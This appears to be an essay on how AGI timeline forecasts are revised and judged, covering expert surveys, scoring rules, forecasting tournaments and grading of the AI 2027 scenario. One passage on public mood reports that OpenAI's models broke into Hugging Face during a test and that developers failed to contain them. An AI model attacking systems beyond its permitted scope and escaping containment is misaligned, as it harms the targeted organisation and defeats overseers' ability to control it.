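The Forecasting Research Institute avoids some of these problems by surveying the same people repeatedly. Its panel includes AI experts and superforecasters, people who have done unusually well in forecasting tournaments. The institute defines AGI as AI that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

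In April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, and the superforecasters expected it in 2047.

The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that the panel won't agree by 2100. When that chance is included, the overall probability reaches 50% only when the conditional probability reaches 62.5% (0.8 × 62.5% = 50%). The experts' conditional forecast was 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so the overall median is around 2057. This is approximate because it combines medians from separate questions, but a newspaper that reported "experts expect AGI by 2050" would be giving a date about seven years too early.

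The panel's members revised their views much less than forecasters who publish their own dates. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, the institute asked how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a "technology of the decade", 8 one of the century and 9 one of the millennium. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of the participants stayed within one point of their first answer, while 15% moved up by more than a point and 11% moved down by more than a point.

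The institute has also had trouble with wording. One question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked what share of the panel would later choose each as the best match for what had happened. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute's announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, presented as a 23% chance. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by titotal, pointed out that these are different quantities. A panellist who is sure that AI will progress slowly, but expects 23% of the panel to call it rapid, should answer 23% despite giving rapid progress no chance. The institute corrected its report in December 2025.

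Another criticism was that the "slow" scenario was already ambitious. It included AI that could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and robots that could unload a dishwasher in some homes. The post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's...* argues that this could have drawn answers toward faster progress, since respondents couldn't choose "none of these". One of the report's authors replied that "best match" covers slower outcomes and that the panel could understand this.

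The same post cites an extreme example of a wording effect from the institute's own work in 2023. When people were asked for a percentage, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5%. The median was 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower, when people were asked for "1 in X" odds and given examples such as being struck by lightning. The report's author objected that very small probabilities are a special case. AGI dates are probably less sensitive to wording, but in the AI Impacts surveys they still differed by decades depending on how the question was worded.

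### Motives, and what they can show

People at AI companies expect faster progress than the public does. In August 2026, 91% of Anthropic's staff thought AI would make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults, according to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*. The staff use the newest models every day, but they have an interest in their employer's success.

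Company leaders have an even clearer motive, because the prospect of imminent AGI helps them raise money and recruit. Critics complain that some leaders keep predicting AGI the same number of years away as time passes. In 2023 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that within two or three years AI might seem like a generally well-educated person in an hour's conversation. About 18 months later he forecast a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", possibly by 2026 or 2027. Doing original science is much harder than holding an hour's conversation, so the two statements don't show that Amodei postponed his forecast, although one critic read them that way.

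Elon Musk's forecasts for self-driving cars are a better example. By one critic's account, he said nearly every year from 2015 to 2025 that full autonomy was about a year away. A forecaster can honestly predict the same wait every year if the event is equally likely to happen in each one. But even if Musk had meant only a 50% chance each time, the probability of ten failures in a row would be about 1 in 1,000. His record is direct evidence of error, which critics can show without knowing his motives.

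A motive for making a statement makes the statement less informative, but not false. Suppose an executive has a 90% chance of announcing that AGI is near if it is, and an 80% chance if it isn't. A listener who thought there was a 20% chance that AGI was near should raise that estimate to only about 22% after the announcement. An executive who admits to a delay provides stronger evidence, because the admission goes against the company's interests.

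Critics can also be wrong when they guess at motives. In 2025, some thought Anthropic's revenue forecast of $34.5 billion for 2027 showed that the company didn't believe what it said about AGI. By the third quarter of 2026, its annualized revenue was already about twice that. The forecast was too low, so it was poor evidence that Anthropic had been exaggerating.

Sceptics have motives too. A researcher known for saying that language models will never lead to AGI would be embarrassed to be wrong, and may be raising money for a different approach. Politicians who oppose regulation benefit if AGI seems far away. Lovely reports in *Neomajni pesimisti napovedujejo pogubo* that after GPT-5 disappointed many users in 2025, David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, two technology investors advising the White House, declared that predictions of imminent AGI had been wrong. It was too early to know that, because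 most of the predicted dates hadn't passed.

Belonging to a group with a known leaning isn't evidence that a forecaster is wrong either. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that, in a contest to predict AI progress in 2025, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as everyone else.

### The pull of public mood

Public mood can affect forecasters who have no financial interest in the answer. In late 2025, people were talking about an AI bubble, and many thought GPT-5 was a step backward, although it had set benchmark records. METR's time horizons were growing faster than in 2024, which disappointed only forecasters who, like Greenblatt, had expected an even larger speed-up.

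According to a *Bloomberg* article on Insider.gr, fears of an AI catastrophe reached the general public in the summer of 2026, after about two years in which the people expressing them had seemed to be losing the argument. In July, OpenAI revealed that its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. By September, an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a public warning, and OpenAI's president had hinted that the company's new model might begin the age of AGI.

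The break-in showed that AI agents could carry out a complicated attack and that their developers had failed to contain them. It was some evidence about ability, but much stronger evidence about safety. A resignation mostly shows how worried one person is. Forecasters who moved their AGI dates earlier because the news had become more frightening were partly treating evidence of danger as evidence that AGI would arrive sooner.

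The public's expectations changed less than someone reading the headlines might think. In a September survey, 44% of American adults expected AI to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, up from 39% in August.

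## How revisions are judged against events

Nobody can check the public's forecast of a Nobel-level discovery until 2030, and forecasts of AGI may take much longer to check. If a forecaster's median is 2032 and AGI hasn't arrived by 2033, the forecast wasn't necessarily wrong, because the forecaster gave later dates a 50% chance. AGI will arrive only once, and one event is little evidence of a forecaster's reliability. To judge a revision sooner, people have to use predictions about nearer events, then decide how much those events reveal about AGI.

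### Scoring a revision

The usual measure for such predictions is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and what happened:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. *Human judgement forecasting tournaments*, a study of public health trainees in England, uses this version. Some researchers double the score, which makes the worst possible score 2 instead of 1.

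Suppose a forecaster raises their forecast for an event from 30% to 60%. If the event happens, the revision reduces the squared-error penalty from 0.49 (0.7²) to 0.16 (0.4²), a difference of 0.33. If it doesn't happen, the revision increases the penalty from 0.09 to 0.36, a difference of 0.27. The revision therefore improves the expected score if the event's real chance is above 45%, halfway between the two forecasts. Forecasters get the best expected score by stating exactly what they believe.

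The timing of a revision also affects the score, because tournaments usually score each day's forecast and average the results. If a question stays open for 90 days and the event then happens, someone who moves from 30% to 60% after 30 days averages 0.27. Someone who makes the same revision after 60 days averages a worse 0.38. The difference illustrates the penalty for the kind of delay Mowshowitz complained about when he said people should have revised their AGI forecasts months before the METR report.

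We can eventually score Ryan Greenblatt's three forecasts for full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 (25%, then 15%, then about 26%) in this way. They will score 0.56, 0.72 and 0.55 if it happens by then, and 0.06, 0.02 and 0.07 if it doesn't. His August 2025 cut to 15% will look like a mistake in the first case and good judgement in the second.

### Frequent, small revisions

The best evidence on how skilled forecasters change their minds comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers. It recruited thousands of volunteers for a forecasting tournament on world politics between 2011 and 2015. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) analysed 515 volunteers who had worked alone and revised their forecasts on at least ten questions.

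On average, these volunteers revised once per question and moved their forecasts by 20 percentage points. The most accurate forecasters revised often and in small steps. People with smaller and more frequent revisions than the median averaged 0.15 on the scale used above, while those with larger and rarer revisions averaged 0.22. Superforecasters, the top 2% in each season, revised about four times per question and moved their forecasts by 11 points on average.

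Making small revisions and making frequent ones seem to reflect different skills. People who made small revisions tended to have accurate first forecasts and so had less to correct. Those who made frequent revisions started no better than others but improved as they took in more information. People who kept re-entering the same number did worse.

These results don't mean that forecasters should deliberately make smaller revisions. When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated the scores as if everyone had moved 30% less, final forecasts became up to 4% less accurate. Moving 20% to 30% more would have improved them by only 0.3%. An hour of training did help, even though it didn't tell people to make smaller revisions. As Atanasov explains in Scientific American's *How the Best Forecasters Predict Events Such as Election Outcomes*, the training taught them to average conflicting evidence, such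 as two polls that show different candidates ahead, and to start from how similar cases had turned out.

Greenblatt's two revisions, of 10 and 11 points, were about the size of a typical superforecaster's in the tournament that Atanasov and colleagues studied. But half the tournament's questions closed within 81 days, and news about them mostly arrived gradually. They warn that their findings may not apply where a few results are very informative, as in drug trials. METR's November report on Anthropic could be such a result, so a large revision in response wouldn't by itself show poor judgement.

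### The AI Digest survey of 2025

Around the end of 2024, AI Digest, a publication about AI progress, asked 421 people to predict the state of AI a year later. It recruited them mainly through its newsletter and social media. Nearly three-quarters had some professional or academic experience of AI, though few had more than five years. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and 90% by 2040.

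The table compares the median forecasts Epoch AI reported with the results. On RE-Bench, the set of research-engineering tasks, a strong human solution scores 1. SWE-bench Verified tests repairs to real software, Cybench tests hacking, OSWorld tests simple computer use, and FrontierMath tests very hard mathematics. Revenue is the combined annualised figure for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Some participants also gave a range they were 80% sure would contain the answer, and the last column shows how often it did.

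| Question | At the start | Median forecast | Result | 80% ranges containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55%, soon 72% | 88% | 81% | 87% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 2%, soon 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |

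The forecasters predicted two benchmarks almost exactly and came fairly close on two others. Their Cybench forecast was 20 points too low, partly because many expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores, which might attract scrutiny.

Participants were more optimistic about AI than almost anyone, but they still underestimated revenue, which was their worst miss. The starting figure they received was out of date, and the correct one was about $6.4 billion. Even with the correct figure, the many participants who expected revenue to double or triple in a year would have forecast at most $19.2 billion. Revenue grew 4.8-fold.

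The forecasters also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share. So a forecaster can overestimate one effect of AI and underestimate another in the same year.

One revision in the FrontierMath answers can already be checked. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best score jumped from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result before the announcement and about 10% above it afterwards, so the revision removed roughly two-thirds of the error but went slightly too far. Epoch's writer overshot by more, expecting a score clearly above 50% and considering even 75% reasonable.

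### Why equal accuracy hasn't settled the dispute

People who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no better at predicting the benchmarks than those who expected it later. Individual scores ran from about −6 to 2, with higher scores being better. The early group averaged −0.014 and the later group +0.059. If the two groups were equally skilled, chance would produce a gap this large about 39% of the time.

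By Bayes' rule, a benchmark score can't favour one view over another if it was equally likely under both. Lifland and Erdil could agree that AI would score 81% on SWE-bench Verified and still disagree by more than a decade about when AGI will arrive. Lifland thinks benchmark progress is good evidence of how close AI is to automating research. Erdil thinks it is much weaker evidence, because benchmark tasks leave out most of what makes remote work difficult. RE-Bench, for example, gives quick feedback on self-contained problems, whereas real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many projects at once.

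An event can test the forecasters' disagreement only if they assign it different probabilities. AI doing a researcher's whole job would be such an event. So would substantial acceleration at an AI company before most of the economy had automated, because Erdil didn't expect that to happen. Another year of accurate benchmark forecasts would not test the disagreement.

The survey was also a weak test of real sceptics. Since 90% of participants expected human-level AI by 2040, most of the "later" group expected it during the 2030s. Their good scores don't show that people who expect it in the 2060s predict benchmarks equally well.

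### Cotra's own scorecard

Ajeya Cotra, who finished third in the survey, reviewed her answers on her blog Planned Obsolescence. She had overestimated progress on every benchmark except FrontierMath, which she forecast a week before o3 appeared. She had also predicted revenue of about $17 billion, little more than half the actual figure. People are often accused of the opposite errors, underestimating benchmark scores and overestimating AI's usefulness.

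Her scorecard supports a later AGI date if benchmarks are the better guide to progress, because they rose more slowly than she expected, and an earlier date if revenue is the better guide. She first blamed her revenue error on confusing total with annualised revenue, since total revenue for 2025 was close to $17 billion. Then she realised that she must have multiplied the starting figure by a growth rate, so the confusion couldn't explain the mistake. Forecasters who don't write down their reasoning can easily learn the wrong lesson from an error.

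For 2026 Cotra made her predictions easier to check. She expected combined revenue of $110 billion and gave a 60% chance that it would fall between $60 billion and $300 billion. Anthropic alone was earning at a rate of $68 billion a year by the third quarter. She also listed five tasks that AI would probably be able to do by December and five that it probably wouldn't, with about 80% confidence in each. She thought AI could organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests, for instance, but not a wedding for 100.

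Even ten such predictions are a weak test. If someone's 80% forecasts are calibrated and the events are independent, they will still get three or fewer out of five right about 26% of the time. A low-probability forecast is an even weaker test when the event doesn't happen. Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of 2026, meaning that the leading company could fire all its technical staff and lose less than a quarter of its speed. If the year ends without it, a rival who said 1% will have done only slightly better, having given that outcome 99% to Cotra's 90%. If it does happen, Cotra will have given it ten times the probability the rival did.

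### The tournament of 2022

In the summer and autumn of 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and experts about threats to humanity, including AI. By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities participants had assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred.

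| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. If the four results were independent, the superforecasters' forecasts would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening, and the experts' about 1 in 500. But the results shared a cause, which was that language models improved faster than people expected. They are closer to one large surprise than four separate ones, so they justify a much smaller revision to a forecast than those odds suggest.

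Across all 38 of the tournament's questions, experts answering in their own field and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology. For example, experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50.

Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Many questions suited these rules because they concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that changed slowly. But predicting no change would have failed badly on the AI benchmarks. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still didn't clearly beat extending the current trend.

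The institute hoped that people's accuracy on short-term questions would show whose long-term views to trust. It found almost no correlation between people's accuracy and how likely they thought a catastrophe was by 2100. With only 38 questions, the study could have missed a modest relationship. Still, a good score on questions about benchmarks or energy prices does not prove that a forecaster's AGI date is sound.

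A more direct test comes in 2030. Participants estimated the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put it at 1% and experts at 9%. If he doesn't, both groups will get excellent scores, and the question will hardly distinguish between them.

### Grading AI 2027 by its pace

AI 2027 makes many predictions for particular dates. Its authors compare these with events to estimate how fast AI is moving relative to the scenario, then make their forecast slower or faster to match. A pace of 100% means events are keeping up with the scenario, and 50% means they are taking twice as long.

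AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) put progress at about 65% of the pace AI 2027 had predicted. Results varied widely across predictions. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, ahead of the predicted $18 billion, but the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 74.5% by mid-2025, far below the predicted 85%.

In the scenario, AI takes over coding around January 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the same progress would take about 32 months (21 ÷ 0.65), which moves the date to December 2027.

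| Pace relative to AI 2027 | Months needed | AI takes over coding |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 35 | March 2028 |
| 65% | 32 | December 2027 |
| 75% | 28 | August 2027 |
| 90% | 23 | March 2027 |

This assumes the pace stays constant. In February the group expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, and its own model then put the takeover of coding in mid-2028 and superintelligence in mid-2030.

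By August, Lifland and colleagues put the pace at roughly 70% to 90%. Kokotajlo used 75% as his central figure and therefore moved his automated-coder date one month earlier. But part of the rise from 65% may come from changes to the list of predictions. The group had dropped older items, such as the mid-2025 benchmark scores, which included the disappointing SWE-bench result. It had also dropped some predictions about computing power, where AI had mostly kept pace, so it's unclear which way the changes moved the average.

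The pace also depends partly on the group's judgement about how to combine its results. In February, averaging all 15 predictions individually would have given 75% instead of 65%, because seven concerned computing power. The group averaged by category to stop that subject from dominating, which is sensible for a forecast that depends mainly on ability.

The same measure can be on pace with one version of a forecast and behind another. METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 104% of the speed implied by a central run of the forecasting group's original model, but at only 66% of the speed shown on the graph the group had published. The graph contained an error, so the 104% figure is a better test of what the model implied, while the 66% figure tests the forecast readers saw.

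AI's speed-up of research had the lowest pace in the grading. One of the graders explained in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts that this was mostly because the group had lowered its estimate of the speed-up in early 2025. Its estimate for the end of 2025 was then close to what it had originally assumed for the start of the scenario. The low pace therefore partly reflects a correction to an earlier estimate, as well as slow progress since.

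Three months after the August grading, METR's report on Anthropic led to the opposite conclusion. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was making progress about 1.7 times as fast, which put it five months ahead of the scenario. But time horizons look likely to fall behind. At the speed of AI 2027, the original model predicted an 80% horizon of about 120 hours, or three working weeks, by the end of 2026. The best figure in May was about four hours. If it doubled every 3.6 months, it would still be less than 20 hours by December.

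AI is therefore well behind the scenario when judged by time horizons, but ahead of it when judged by research acceleration. Averaging the two into a single pace would hide this disagreement. The acceleration estimate bears more directly on whether AI can improve itself, but it covers one company, and outsiders can't fully inspect the evidence for it.

### Greenblatt's test of Anthropic's prediction

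Forecasters can guard against choosing convenient measures afterwards by saying in advance what they expect to see. In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI", meaning AI at least as capable as Nobel laureates in most fields, in late 2026 or early 2027. Late in 2025, Greenblatt tried to make this forecast checkable in an essay for Redwood Research.

He took powerful AI to mean AI that could do virtually all AI research, most scientific research that people can do remotely, and the vast majority of remote office jobs. He wrote that the prediction would have failed if AI obviously couldn't do any of these by the start of July 2027. He gave the prediction about a 6% chance of coming true.

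Greenblatt didn't want to wait until July 2027, so he compressed the sequence of events in AI 2027 to 60% of its length, with powerful AI arriving in March 2027. This gave him a series of earlier markers.

| Date | Research engineers' speed with AI | Work that AI usually completes |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8x | Tasks that take an engineer a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3x | Tasks that take two weeks |
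| September 2026 | About 5x | Tasks that take many months |
| December 2026 | – | Virtually all research engineering |
| February 2027 | – | Virtually all AI research |

Greenblatt himself expected December 2026 to look roughly like March in this timeline. He said that if AI was keeping up with the timeline in June, he would give full automation of AI research a 20% chance by May 2027 and move his median for it to around mid-2029. If progress was faster than he expected but slower than the timeline, he said he would move his forecast earlier and Anthropic should move its own later.

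The evidence so far mostly fits that last case. Greenblatt estimated that AI's time horizon on an AI company's own engineering work was about half the figure METR measured. By that estimate, METR's November figure of 27 hours would correspond to about 13 hours of such work, or less than two working days. That is more than he expected, but far short of the two-week tasks on the timeline for June. He had already raised his forecast in early 2026, which is the direction he had said such evidence would move it.

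Anthropic does better in the other column. Its staff reported in April that AI made them four times as fast at coding, ahead of the timeline's figure for June. But Greenblatt's measure includes meetings and design as well as coding, and he privately estimated that AI made research labour overall only 1.7 times as productive. Anthropic may also have unreleased models with longer time horizons, so the markers are evidence against its prediction, but not conclusive evidence.

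Anthropic never gave a probability, which makes its prediction hard to score. Greenblatt assumed that it meant about 50%. If so, a failure would be only modest evidence against the company's judgement, because Anthropic would have thought failure as likely as success. After a failure, someone who initially trusted Anthropic and Greenblatt equally would move to about 65% in Greenblatt's favour, because he gave failure a probability of 94%, against the assumed 50% for Anthropic. If powerful AI did arrive on time, the same person would move to about 89% in Anthropic's favour (50% against 6%).

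Dario Amodei's earlier prediction that AI would write 90% of code by about September 2025 shows the risk of choosing a poor marker. Greenblatt thought this hadn't happened, but also that it wouldn't have revealed much if it had. AI was probably already writing most of the code that Anthropic's staff added to shared projects, yet staff said it made them only 20% to 40% faster.

### ARC-AGI-2 and the meaning of a low bar

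Sceptics have also named markers in advance. In April 2025 one predicted that AGI would neither exist nor be imminent at the start of 2030, and pointed to ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that people find easy but on which most models scored zero at the time. The sceptic called it a low bar, and said that a high score within several years would show incremental progress towards AGI, though even 100% wouldn't mean that AGI had arrived. Continued low scores would show slow progress or none.

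In May 2025, Chollet and colleagues, who created the test, reported that OpenAI's o3 scored 3%. A year and a half later, in November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize results that Mowshowitz quoted.

The sceptic said before the result that a score like this wouldn't be AGI, and is entitled to say so now. But the sceptic should still raise the forecast. If continued failure would have been evidence against AGI by 2030, success must be evidence for it, by conservation of expected evidence. Suppose the sceptic started at 2%, and thought a score this high by late 2026 had a 95% chance if AGI was coming by 2030 and a 30% chance if it wasn't. The forecast should then triple to about 6%, which is still very sceptical.

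The low scores of 2025 were weaker evidence than they looked, because people who design AI benchmarks usually choose tasks that current models fail. A new benchmark will therefore start with low scores even when AI is improving quickly. One reader raised this objection at the time, and another suggested that scores might jump within a generation or two of models. The rate at which scores rise after launch is better evidence than the starting scores, though developers may by then be training models for that kind of task.

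The same sceptic proposed a harder test, which is whether businesses can increase profits by replacing workers with AI in several kinds of job that nobody can reduce to written instructions. This test is closer to the disagreement about AGI, but without a date or a threshold it would be easy to keep saying that AI had not yet passed.

### What to ask of a revision

A reader can judge much of a revision before AGI arrives. The forecaster should give probabilities from before and after the revision for the same milestone, defined the same way. They should name the evidence that changed their mind and explain why it justifies a change of that size. They should say what they expect to see next and what result would make them revise again.

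Greenblatt's longer forecast of August 2025 meets most of these conditions. He kept the event and the deadline fixed, and he named his evidence, chiefly GPT-5 and the absence of a jump in time horizons. To explain the size of the change, he described how quickly horizons would have to double for automation to come before 2029, a pace he thought unlikely. He didn't derive his new figure of 15% exactly from this, but readers could see which assumption to dispute. A few months later he added the dated markers in his essay on Anthropic.

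He expected horizons to double about every 170 days, but that soon looked too slow, and he reversed the revision. That doesn't make the original revision unreasonable. Because he had stated his assumption, he and his readers could discover the problem within months, while AGI was still years away.

In April 2026, the AI Futures Project moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The milestone stayed the same, although the group hadn't yet settled whether its dates accounted for a deliberate slowdown. The group named its evidence and changed specific inputs in a public model, so readers could test the effect of each change. The weakest step was lowering Kokotajlo's estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need, because that change rested on his impression of one model. A reader who didn't share that impression could keep the old estimate and get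 a later date.

The group had also listed what it would watch during 2026, including research speed-ups, revenue and time horizons, and the value each would have if events kept pace with the scenario. It planned to publish new forecasts every quarter. But it didn't say how far a particular result would move its medians, which Greenblatt had done for June. So a reader who sees the time horizon falling behind the scenario can't tell how much later Kokotajlo's date should be.
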